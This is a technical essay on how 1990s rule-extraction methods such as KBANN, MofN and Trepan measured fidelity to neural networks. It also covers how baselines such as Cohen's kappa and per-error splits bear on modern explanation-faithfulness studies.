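# Fidelity measures in 1990s neural-network rule extraction and their fate in modern explanation methods

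## Rule extraction and what fidelity means

Rule extraction means producing if-then rules, or a decision tree, that describe what a trained neural network does. Researchers took it up in the late 1980s. By then, neural networks had begun to predict better than other learning programs on some problems, but anyone who wanted to know how a network reached its outputs found only a long list of numbers. Extracted rules are readable, but they are a separate model that may not behave like the network. Researchers called the closeness of the match fidelity and usually measured it as the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. People who build explanations for present-day AI systems have the same problem, but they more often call this closeness faithfulness.

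### A trained network and its weights

The networks in question consist of layers of simple units. Each unit has an activation, a number that typically lies between 0 and 1. The input units take their activations from the case at hand: a patient's cholesterol level, say, or whether a symptom is present. Every later unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, adds a constant of its own, and passes the total through a function that squashes it into the allowed range. In symbols, for unit $i$ receiving from units $j$,

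$$net_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \theta_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-net_i}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is a weight, $a_j$ an activation and $\theta_i$ the unit's constant, or bias. At the last layer a decision procedure turns activations into a class, for instance by picking the most active output unit. Training starts from examples with known answers. An algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts it a little in the direction that reduces the error, over and over. Once the layout is fixed, the weights and biases hold everything the network has learned.

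A positive weight pushes the next unit up and a negative one pushes it down, so a single weight is easy to understand. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives several reasons why a whole network is hard to understand. One is the number of weights. His networks for diagnosing heart disease had 267 weights and biases on average, and those for finding protein-coding stretches of DNA had 2,641, which is tiny by later standards but already too many to take in. The hidden units, which lie between input and output, are a worse difficulty. They combine features, so the effect of one feature on the output can depend on the values of others, and can even change direction. A hidden unit also doesn't usually stand for anything a doctor or biologist would recognize. A meaningful concept often corresponds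 to a pattern of activation across many hidden units, each of which takes part in many other patterns.

### What rule extraction tried to supply

Rule extraction was an attempt to produce a readable model while keeping the predictive accuracy of a neural network. Decision-tree programs, which were common by 1990, already produced readable models in the form of flowcharts of tests. But Craven argues that no learning method is best for every problem, and that on some problems networks predict new cases better than trees do. He defines rule extraction as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". These two goals conflict, because a short description of a complicated function has to leave something out.

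People had practical uses in mind for extracted rules. A hospital might want to check a diagnostic system before trusting it, and a scientist might hope to find a regularity in the rules that nobody had noticed in the data. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that neural networks might not reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997), in *The truth is in there*, distinguished two kinds of explanation that were missing, one of how a network arrives at a specific decision and one of all the knowledge embedded in it. Rule extraction in the 1990s mainly aimed to explain the network's knowledge as a whole, whereas much of the later work on explanation aimed to explain single decisions, which changes what there is to measure.

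Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Stephen Gallant's "connectionist expert systems" of 1988, which used a network as the knowledge base and extracted logical rules from it to explain its inferences. In the same year, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published a medical diagnosis system with extracted rules, the first entry in Duch's list of early papers in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found many from the 1990s, fewer afterwards, and a revival when interpretability became a concern again. They tentatively suggest that the decline followed a loss of interest in neural networks generally. Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, complained that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had made less impact than it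 should have.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

The 1995 survey sorted extraction methods along five dimensions. The one that remained in use was "translucency", the extent to which a method examines the internal workings of the network.

A decompositional method uses a network's weights to derive rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines those rules. Craven illustrates this with a network of five inputs and three hidden units. The output unit fires if any hidden unit fires. The first hidden unit fires when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, the second when $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all true, and the third when $x_5$ is true. Substituting the hidden-unit rules into the output rule gives a rule that uses only the inputs: the output unit fires when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, when $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all true, or when $x_5$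 is true.

Searching for rules one unit at a time leaves fewer candidates to check. A candidate rule over $n$ true-or-false inputs can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so there are $3^n$ candidates. Within a single unit, the sign of an input's weight determines which way that input pushes, so one of the two requirements can be ruled out. This leaves $2^n$ candidates, which for five inputs means 32 instead of 243. The number still grows exponentially, so most methods of the period capped the length of the rules or limited the search in some other way.

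Extracting rules unit by unit requires two assumptions, which *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an early paper by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, attributes to almost every extraction method of its day. The first is that training does not much change what a unit stands for, so a label attached to the unit beforehand still fits. The second is that a unit is either fully on or fully off, since only then can a logical rule describe it. Craven doubted that ordinary networks satisfy the second assumption, because hidden units often use intermediate activations. He also noticed that unit-by-unit rule sets tend to get longer as the network gets bigger, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Researchers often avoided the problem of intermediate activations by changing how they trained the network so that its units would be rule-like, but they were then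 explaining a different network from the one somebody else might have wanted explained.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and learn rules or a tree from the resulting pairs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes the best-known example, Trepan, which grows a decision tree from a network's responses to queries. Pedagogical methods work on almost any classifier, neural or not, but thirty true-or-false inputs already allow more than a billion combinations. The method therefore has to choose which combinations to try, and its description will be best where it tried most.

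The line between the two approaches is not always clear. Thrun's validity interval analysis, described in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tests a rule by calculating the range of activations each unit could have while the rule's conditions hold. This calculation requires the weights, but Zhou lists the method as pedagogical, presumably because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs without referring to hidden units. The 1995 survey also had an "eclectic" class for methods that combine the two approaches.

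Craven calls decompositional methods, which read weights unit by unit, "local" and pedagogical ones "global". In current usage, a local explanation instead concerns a single input or its neighbourhood.

### The four criteria of 1995

Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging the rules themselves: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Nine years later, Zhou described this framework as still prevailing and gave the usual way of measuring each criterion.

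Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network assign the same class. Write $f_R$ for the function that the rules compute, $f_N$ for the network's, and $X$ for the test set. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}\left[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\right]$$

that is, one minus the probability of disagreement. Accuracy has the same form, with the true answer $h(x)$ in place of the network's output:

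$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}\left[f_R(x) \neq h(x)\right]$$

The formulas for accuracy and fidelity differ by one symbol, and the two quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose a network and a rule set each classify 90% of cases correctly in a two-class problem. If they make their mistakes on different cases, they disagree on 20% of cases, and fidelity is 80%. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rules describe the network. When the network misclassifies a case, a rule set cannot both match the network and be correct, and Zhou based a critique of the whole framework on that conflict.

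The choice of test set matters as much as the formula. Craven measured fidelity on examples held back from the extraction method, and gives two reasons. Held-back examples give an unbiased estimate because the method has not been fitted to them. They also come from the real distribution of cases, so a disagreement counts in proportion to how often that sort of case occurs. This weighting is a choice about what to measure. A rule set with 95% fidelity on typical patients may be badly wrong about the network's behaviour on rare ones, and those errors will barely affect the percentage.

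Extracted rules are consistent when different training sessions yield rules that classify the test examples in the same way. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) takes both this criterion and fidelity from the 1995 survey. It measures consistency as the probability, over the test set, that the trees from all $S$ training sessions give the same output. This depends on network training as well as rule extraction. If two training runs produce networks that behave differently, perfectly faithful rules will differ too, so low consistency is not necessarily caused by the extraction method. The word has since acquired other meanings. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), a rule set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules at once, which is a logical property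 that does not depend on test examples.

In practice, researchers measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions per rule. For trees, Craven counted the internal nodes and the references to features, and Schaaf and colleagues used the average number of decisions needed to reach a prediction. None of these measures involves asking readers anything. Craven admitted that measuring comprehensibility is problematic, but defended the counts by arguing that people prefer simple concepts, other things being equal. That premise seems reasonable for comparing two trees over the same features, but it is much weaker for comparing a tree with some other kind of description.

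### A unit with five inputs

Craven's thesis contains an example small enough to check by hand. A single output unit has five true-or-false inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold term of −9. In place of the squashing function it has a hard threshold, so it fires (outputs 1) exactly when

$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 0x_4 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0$$

with true counted as 1 and false as 0. If $x_1$ is false, the left side reaches at most $4 + 4 - 9 = -1$ and the unit cannot fire. If $x_1$ is true, the other inputs have to make up a shortfall of 3, and since their weights come in fours this means $x_2 + x_3 - x_5 \geq 1$. Another way to put that condition is that at least two of the three statements "$x_2$ is true", "$x_3$ is true" and "$x_5$ is false" hold. This is an M-of-N condition, the form of rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted from networks trained on DNA sequences. Four of the eight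 settings of those three inputs satisfy it. The input $x_4$ has no effect and doubles the count, so the unit fires on 8 of the 32 possible inputs.

Craven writes the same behaviour as three ordinary rules. The unit fires if

- $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true;
- $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false;
- $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_5$ is false.

The conditions of the middle rule contribute $6 + 4 - 9 = 1$, which is already above zero, and the inputs it leaves open cannot lower the total ($x_3$ adds 0 or 4, $x_4$ adds nothing). The unit therefore fires whenever the rule applies. The rule is also as general as it can be. If the condition on $x_5$ were dropped, the total could fall to −3, and the unit would no longer fire every time the rule applied. Together, the three rules cover all 8 firing inputs and no others, which gives a fidelity of 100%.

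Rules extracted from real networks seldom match them this well. Poorer descriptions of the unit can be scored over all 32 inputs with equal weight. The description "the unit never fires" is wrong on the 8 inputs where the unit fires and right on the other 24, so its fidelity is 75%. The rule "fires when $x_1$ is true" predicts firing on 16 inputs, which include all 8 where the unit fires and 8 where it does not, so its fidelity is also 75%. Craven's middle rule, used alone, correctly predicts firing on 4 inputs but misses the other 4, so its fidelity is 87.5%.

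The rules "fires when $x_1$ is true" and "never fires" have equal scores, but they should not. The first identifies the one input that must be true for the unit to fire. The second contains no information about the inputs and scores well because the unit is usually off.

### Agreement needs a baseline

Statisticians have a standard correction for this, Cohen's kappa, which began as a way to assess agreement between two judgements in psychological measurement. *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa* (2024) gives it as

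$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. Here "chance" means that the rules and the network each keep their own overall rate of firing but fire independently of one another. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

The unit fires on a quarter of the inputs. The rule "fires when $x_1$ is true" fires on half. If the two were unrelated, both would fire with probability $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ and both would stay off with probability $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, so they would agree half the time. The observed agreement is 0.75, and kappa is $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. For "never fires", chance agreement is already 0.75, nothing remains after subtraction, and kappa is 0. The same arithmetic for the other descriptions gives:

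| Description | Inputs on which it fires | Fidelity | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 16 | 75% | 50% | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$ | 4 | 87.5% | 68.75% | 0.6 |
| All three of Craven's rules | 8 | 100% | 62.5% | 1 |

Kappa gives different scores to the two descriptions that had the same raw fidelity. It also narrows the gap between "$x_1$" and the three-condition rule, from 12.5 percentage points to a tenth of a point on kappa's scale. The smaller gap seems fair, since one rule includes too much and the other too little.

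Kappa also depends on class balance. Suppose that $x_1$ is true in only a tenth of the test cases, while each of the other inputs is still true half the time. The unit now fires 5% of the time, so "never fires" has a fidelity of 95%, though its kappa is still 0. But the kappa of "fires when $x_1$ is true" rises from 0.5 to about 0.64, and that of the three-condition rule from 0.6 to about 0.66, although neither the rules nor the unit has changed. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds that kappa is not robust when one class is much rarer than the other, and proposes a modified version. Neither kappa values nor raw percentages are safely comparable between data sets with very different class balances.

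Another option is to state the baseline explicitly. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) scores an explanatory model by how much it reduces disagreement with the target model, relative to a reference predictor that the evaluator picks. A score of 1 is exact agreement, 0 is no improvement on the reference, and a negative score is worse than the reference. With "never fires" as the reference in Craven's example, "fires when $x_1$ is true" scores 0 and the three-condition rule scores 0.5. The first rule had a kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures whether a rule tracks the network better than an unrelated rule with the same firing rate would, while Burger's score, with this reference, measures whether it makes fewer mistakes than a constant guess. Readers can't determine either from a fidelity of 75% alone.

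The issue still arises well outside rule extraction. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. The classifiers agreed on 56.5% of 2,034 cases of one type, but their kappa was 0.06, which means they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

Extracted rules are now one of several kinds of post-hoc explanation, which are made after training for models that weren't built to be readable. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate another, either everywhere or near one input, as in the LIME method that Burger tests. An attribution scores each input feature's contribution to one output; SHAP is a widely used example. In a replacement model, more readable components run in place of parts of a network. An explanation in words describes what a model, or some part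 of it, responds to, and people or programs can try to predict its behaviour from the description.

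## M-of-N rules from networks that read DNA

A single fidelity percentage lacks a baseline, and it also doesn't show where the rules and the network disagree. Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) addressed the second problem by reporting agreement overall and separately for the examples the network classified correctly and incorrectly. The rules reproduced the network's correct answers very well but its mistakes badly.

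### Building rules into a network

These networks were unusual because they started out as rules. Biologists already had rough rules for recognizing certain stretches of DNA, and Towell and Shavlik wanted to improve them. Their system, KBANN, translates the rules into a network and corrects it through ordinary training on examples. Extraction then turns the trained network back into rules.

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik translate rules into a network by turning each conclusion into a unit and each condition into a connection. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, which they found to work well, and one that must be false gets −4. The bias in these papers is a threshold that the unit subtracts from its incoming total. For a rule with $P$ conditions that must be true, the threshold is $(P - \tfrac{1}{2}) \times 4$.

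For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", the unit's threshold is 10. The unit receives 12 when the rule holds, which is 2 above the threshold, and at most 8 when any condition fails. The squashing function turns these inputs into an activation of about 0.88 when the rule holds and at most about 0.12 when it doesn't.

If any one of several conditions is enough for a conclusion, the threshold is 2, so that a single active connection exceeds it. When a conclusion has alternative rules with several conditions each, every rule needs its own hidden unit. Suppose that conditions 1 to 3 form one rule and conditions 4 to 7 form another. If all seven fed the same unit, any threshold low enough for both rules to activate it would also let mixtures such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it.

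KBANN then adds inputs that don't appear in the rules and connections with weights near zero, so that training can use evidence the biologists had left out. A network built from rules starts with confident answers, and training with the standard error function hardly changes a confident answer even when it is wrong. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy instead.

They tested the system on two problems. The first was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA before genes where the protein RNA polymerase binds. Each example is a sequence of 57 nucleotides, of which DNA has four kinds, and the data contain 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The biologists' rules require a promoter to have two binding sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist in the helix. The rules were so strict that they matched none of the promoters. Their accuracy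 was still 50%, because they matched none of the other sequences either.

The other problem was to find splice junctions, the points at which a cell cuts out superfluous DNA while making a protein. The centre of each 60-nucleotide sequence is the start of a superfluous stretch, the end of one, or neither. About half of the examples are "neither". The biologists' rules classified 61% correctly, again mostly by answering "neither". Towell and Shavlik used a random 1,000 of the 3,190 examples because their computing power was limited.

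### The six steps of MofN

The extraction algorithm, MofN, relies on the fact that the weights in these networks tend to fall into loose groups. If several connections have nearly the same weight, it hardly matters which of them are active, only how many. The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** For each hidden and output unit, it repeatedly merges the two closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
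2. **Average.** It sets every weight in a group to the group's average.
3. **Eliminate.** It removes groups that can never change whether the unit fires. It also removes groups that no training example needs for its correct classification.
4. **Optimize biases.** It freezes the weights and retrains the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
5. **Extract.** It writes each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
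6. **Simplify.** Where it can, it rewrites that rule without weights.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives a small example of elimination. A unit has a threshold of 10.9, three connections with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average weight of 1.1. One strong connection and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong connections alone add up to 12.2. Because the weak connections can never change whether the unit reaches its threshold, the algorithm drops them, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3".

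The 1993 paper illustrates the last two steps with a unit that still has two groups. Writing $n(\ldots)$ for the number of listed conditions that are true, conclusion A holds when

$$10 < 5.1 \times n(B, C, D, E) + 3.5 \times n(X, Y, Z)$$

Two true conditions from the first group contribute 10.2 and suffice. One contributes only 5.1, and a single condition from the second group brings the total to 8.6, so it takes two of them (12.1). With none from the first group, all three from the second are necessary, and they just suffice at 10.5. The weighted rule is therefore equivalent to three simpler ones. A holds if

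- at least 2 of B, C, D and E are true;
- at least 1 of B, C, D and E and at least 2 of X, Y and Z are true;
- X, Y and Z are all true.

Without the M-of-N form, the same behaviour would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 separate rules. If simplification would produce more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted version. Several of the final promoter rules stayed weighted. Towell and Shavlik concede that these rules are "somewhat murky", though far easier to read than the 3,000 connections they came from.

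### Where the rules and the network part

Simplification is exact, so any difference between the rules and the network comes from the earlier steps or from the assumption that units are nearly on or nearly off. Towell and Shavlik thought this assumption was mild, since a steeper squashing function makes any unit behave more like a switch. The assumption held less well for units that did not start out as rules. Towell, Craven and Shavlik added such units to the splice-junction network in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1991), and sometimes had to steepen the units' squashing functions during training to push their outputs towards 0 or 1.

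Even a unit built from a rule can have an activation between 0 and 1. Suppose three units, each with an activation of 0.88, feed a fourth that requires all three. The fourth unit receives about 10.6 instead of the 12 it would get from fully active units, so its activation is only 0.64, whereas the rule's conclusion would be true. These are the values before training, which may move them closer to 0 or 1 or further away.

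Weak connections are the other source of error. If the unit with a threshold of 10.9 had five weak connections instead of four, one strong connection and all the weak ones would reach 11.6, and the unit would fire. The algorithm would still discard the weak group if it made no difference on any training example, and the extracted rule would then miss some inputs on which the unit fires. With negative weights, the rule can instead match inputs on which the unit does not fire. Towell and Shavlik wrote that, short of exactly copying a unit and its connections, "there is no way to limit the kinds of differences" between the rules and a network of reasonable complexity. They expected errors of both omission and commission, mainly from the combined effect of many weak connections.

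### The experiments

For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote a version of the existing approach and called it Subset. It searches for sets of connections whose combined weights exceed the threshold whatever the other connections carry, and turns each set into a rule. To keep the search manageable, they capped the number of sets the program could return. They called Subset a "straw man", but also said algorithms of this type were the state of the art in published work. It produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, many of them repetitive. Some of its promoter rules together listed every pair from a group of three conditions, the 2-of-3 pattern that MofN looks for directly.

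The evaluation used ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. Each time, the researchers divided the examples into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the remaining one, until every part had served as the test set. On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those from Subset and from three programs that learn rules without a network, but did not differ significantly from the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and two of the three programs did not differ significantly in accuracy, and Subset was much worse.

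The promoter rules also had some biological interest. The original rules required every named nucleotide, but one extracted rule for the site near position −35 required any three of five. The networks had also learned to ignore the rules about the twist of the helix. Another rule-refinement program dropped those rules too, so the cause was probably the data rather than MofN.

### Fidelity when the network is right and when it is wrong

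Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy on test examples but fidelity on training examples. They reported these figures:

| Problem | Rules | Overall agreement | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | Subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | Subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

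The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how often the network is right and wrong. This makes it possible to work out the network's accuracy, which the table omits. If $a$ is the share of splice-junction training examples that the network gets right, the MofN row gives

$$0.95a + 0.31(1 - a) = 0.93, \qquad a = \frac{0.62}{0.64} \approx 0.97$$

Allowing for rounding, the share is between 95% and 98%. Each training set had 900 examples, so the network was wrong on about 28 of them. The rules agreed with the network on roughly 9 of those and disagreed on the other 19. They also disagreed with it on about 44 of the 872 or so examples that it got right. About 30% of the disagreements therefore came from the 3% of examples that the network got wrong.

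The overall agreement figure could hardly have revealed this, since it would have been 92% if the rules had reproduced none of the network's mistakes and 95% if they had reproduced all of them. More awkwardly, someone who had never seen the network but always gave the correct answer would agree with it on 97% of these examples, more often than the extracted rules do.

The promoter figures for MofN cannot all be exact, because 98% agreement on the networks' correct answers and 10% on their mistakes cannot average to 99% overall. Rounding could explain this only if the networks made no mistakes, and then the 10% could not have been calculated. The Subset row, which comes from the same networks, implies that they were right on about 95% of promoter training examples. At that accuracy, the MofN figures of 98% and 10% would give an overall agreement of 94%, and even perfect agreement on the correct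 answers would raise it only to 96%. The 99% seems the most likely error, though the table alone isn't enough to confirm it.

MofN reproduced fewer of the network's mistakes than Subset did on both problems, perhaps partly because of its own procedure. The elimination step keeps a group of weights if some training example can't be classified correctly without it, and retraining the thresholds presumably aims at the correct answers too. Both steps move the rules towards the correct answers, and so away from the network where it is wrong. Subset has neither step but also missed most of the mistakes, so these steps can't be the full explanation. Perhaps the network's errors tend to lie close to its thresholds, where any simplification can change the answer. The promoter comparison also rests on only four or five mistakes in each training set of about 95 examples.

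### Why the choice of examples matters

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, which MofN uses in two of its steps, so the result is not the unbiased estimate that held-back examples would give. They could have used test examples, since cross-validation had produced them for every network and they already used them to measure accuracy. Test examples would also have been better for studying the networks' mistakes, because networks usually make more mistakes on new data.

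Towell and Shavlik's own experiments on an artificial problem show that extracted rules can match a network on every training example and still differ from it on other inputs. The problem has only 432 possible inputs, so they could check every one. They gave KBANN deliberately corrupted rules and enlarged the training set until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 inputs correctly. MofN's rules often reached this point with fewer training examples than the network needed. Whenever this happened, the network already classified all its training examples correctly, so the rules agreed with it on 100% of those examples but disagreed with it elsewhere. Towell and Shavlik attributed the difference to chance correlations that the network had stored in its weak connections and that MofN had removed, making the rules more accurate than the network.

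Craven later measured fidelity on held-back examples, using a version of MofN for ordinary networks not built from rules. During training, he added a penalty that pulls each unit's weights into clusters. The rules agreed with the networks on 89.3% of promoter examples and on 91.5% of examples from a task of predicting stress in English words. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 1993, because the networks were different and the promoter set was larger and harder. To his surprise, the penalty barely changed the rules' accuracy, although it shortened the rules for English words. He reported a single fidelity figure for each task, with no separate figure for the examples the networks got wrong.

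Burger defines fidelity as agreement over a stated distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used for fitting. By that definition, Towell and Shavlik's last two columns are two fidelities, one for the inputs that the network handles correctly and another for those it doesn't. Neither is more correct than the other. A reader needs the first to learn how the network usually behaves and the second to find out why it fails.

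### The split in recent work

Recent work on explanations commonly divides examples in various ways, but a separate fidelity figure for the examples the model gets wrong is hard to find. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of measures for explanations, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's, going back to Andrews and colleagues and to Craven and Shavlik. The nearest variant it describes is fidelity for each class, which Moradi and Samwald calculated in 2021 for data with some rare classes. Fidelity for each class exposes a rule like "never fires", but it doesn't isolate the model's mistakes.

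Others divide the examples by difficulty. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) extracts a scorecard from an image classifier. Parts of the picture, such as a row of bus windows, earn points if they cover enough area, and the image belongs to the class if the points reach a set total. Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the scorecards agreed with the classifier 98.4% of the time, with equal weight on the images it accepted and those it rejected. However, most of the rejected images were easy. When the researchers tested against only the five classes that the classifier finds most similar, fidelity was 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. This split is informative, and it is probably related to a split by whether the classifier was right, since a classifier is more likely to err among similar classes. The data would support that split too, since 21 of the 64 test images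 that the classifier called beagles had a different label.

Researchers who ask people to predict a model's output face the same choice. In a user study with pictures of birds, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a prediction as successful if it matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The paper points out that when the model is wrong, a participant who names the bird correctly fails to predict the model's answer, but the score combines these cases with those where the model is right.

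The best recent example comes from Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had language models read explanations of a text classifier and then predict its outputs on new texts. They chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, a design taken from *ConSim* (2025). A language model that ignores the explanation and always gives the correct label therefore scores 0.5, whereas on ordinary data it might score 0.97. A score of 0.7 requires agreement on at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because perfect agreement on the texts it got right contributes only 0.5.

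On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 without seeing an explanation or the classifier's outputs. They evidently make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, so even predicting its mistakes is weak evidence that an explanation helped, unless there is a baseline without explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling a model's errors to bring out what is specific to that model. Their main results still combine the two halves into one score, so the 40% is only a lower bound. The 1993 table is more informative in this respect.

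With the same equal weighting, MofN no longer has a clear advantage in that table. On splice junctions, MofN scores 0.63 and Subset just under 0.63, although their overall agreement differed by seven points. On promoters, Subset scores higher, 0.57 to 0.54, if the doubtful MofN figures are roughly right. All of MofN's advantage in fidelity came from cases that the network classified correctly.

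## Trepan: a decision tree learned by questioning the network

Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, learns a decision tree from a neural network's outputs on queried inputs. It doesn't use the network's weights, unlike Towell and Shavlik's MofN, which works best on networks initially built from rules. Craven also applied Trepan to groups of networks whose predictions are combined. In his experiments, the choice of inputs to query could change fidelity by several percentage points.

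Many earlier methods treated extraction as a search, proposing one rule at a time and checking it against the network. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated it as a learning problem in which the network supplies the labels. Their algorithm still produced rules, and Craven explains in his thesis why he moved to trees. As a rule set grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers yet, whereas a tree of any size assigns a class to every input. A tree also starts as a single leaf and gains one test at a time, so the user can stop it at any size. The 1994 algorithm queried whole regions of inputs at once, which amounts to proving a rule. Trepan queries single inputs, which takes less computation and works for more kinds of model.

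### Growing the tree

Trepan begins with the network's training examples, but replaces their correct classes with the classes that the network assigns, right or wrong. Craven borrows a term from learning theory and calls the network an oracle, since it will label any input the algorithm submits. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with a tree that consists of one leaf.
2. Pick the leaf that accounts for the most disagreement between the tree and the network.
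3. Choose a test for that leaf and split it in two.
4. For each new leaf, collect the training examples that reach it. If there are too few, generate more inputs that would reach it and have the network label them.
5. Give each new leaf the class that the network assigns most often there. If the network almost always gives the same answer, close the leaf to further splitting.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the tree reaches its size limit or no open leaf remains.

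Step 4 addresses a weakness of ordinary decision-tree programs. Every test divides the examples, so the choices deep in a tree are based on very few of them. In the thesis experiments, Trepan used at least 10,000 inputs at each node. If only 40 training examples reached a node, it generated another 9,960.

Step 2 uses a score for each leaf $N$:

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

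Here reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf's class matches the network's answer. Suppose a tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity at the leaf | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

Trepan splits B first, although six times as many inputs reach A. A leaf's score is the share of all inputs that reach it and get a different label from the tree than from the network. The scores therefore add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network, which is 0.073 here, giving a fidelity of 92.7%. If the split raises fidelity among B's inputs from 0.60 to 0.90, B's share of the disagreement falls to 0.010 and the tree's fidelity rises to 95.7%. Trepan then splits A, whose score of 0.030 is higher than the combined score of B's new leaves. The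 score is the most that splitting a leaf could add to the tree's fidelity, and the actual gain may be smaller. A leaf can keep a high score because no available test separates its inputs well.

The rule for closing a leaf also comes down to simple arithmetic. If the network has given every sampled input the same class, the number of inputs needed to be confident about the rest is

$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

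where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and $z$ depends on the confidence required. The conference paper tolerates 5% at 95% confidence, which makes $z$ about 1.645 and $m$ about 51.4, so 52 identical answers are enough. If the network behaves differently on 3% of a leaf's inputs, there is about a one in five chance that none of the 52 will reveal it.

The thesis version of Trepan sets aside a tenth of the training data to choose the tree's final size. It adds one test at a time, so each run produces a series of trees, and it returns the one that agrees most often with the network on the examples set aside. Finally, it merges neighbouring leaves that predict the same class, which makes the tree smaller without changing any prediction.

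### M-of-N tests

Trepan can use M-of-N conditions as tests in its tree, which can make the tree smaller. For example, the five-input unit from Craven's thesis fires when $x_1$ is true and at least two of "$x_2$ is true", "$x_3$ is true" and "$x_5$ is false" hold. A tree can reproduce this unit exactly with two tests, first $x_1$ and then the 2-of-3 condition. A tree that tests one feature at a time would need six.

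To find such a condition, Trepan starts from the best single-feature test and tries to extend it by adding one condition at a time to the list. Each addition either leaves the required number unchanged or raises it by one. Trepan compares candidates by information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer, measured in bits.

In the branch of the example where $x_1$ is true, the unit fires on half of the 16 inputs, so the uncertainty is exactly one bit. Testing $x_2$ alone removes 0.19 bits. Testing whether both $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true removes 0.31. Adding a third condition, "$x_5$ is false", and requiring any two of the three removes the whole bit, because the test then separates firing from non-firing inputs perfectly.

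With thousands of inputs at a node, a search like this can build very long conditions by repeatedly adding tiny improvements. Trepan therefore accepts an extension only if a statistical test shows that it divides the inputs significantly differently from the current condition. It also doesn't let the same feature appear in two M-of-N tests on one path, partly for readability and partly because generating inputs that satisfy several overlapping conditions can be very slow.

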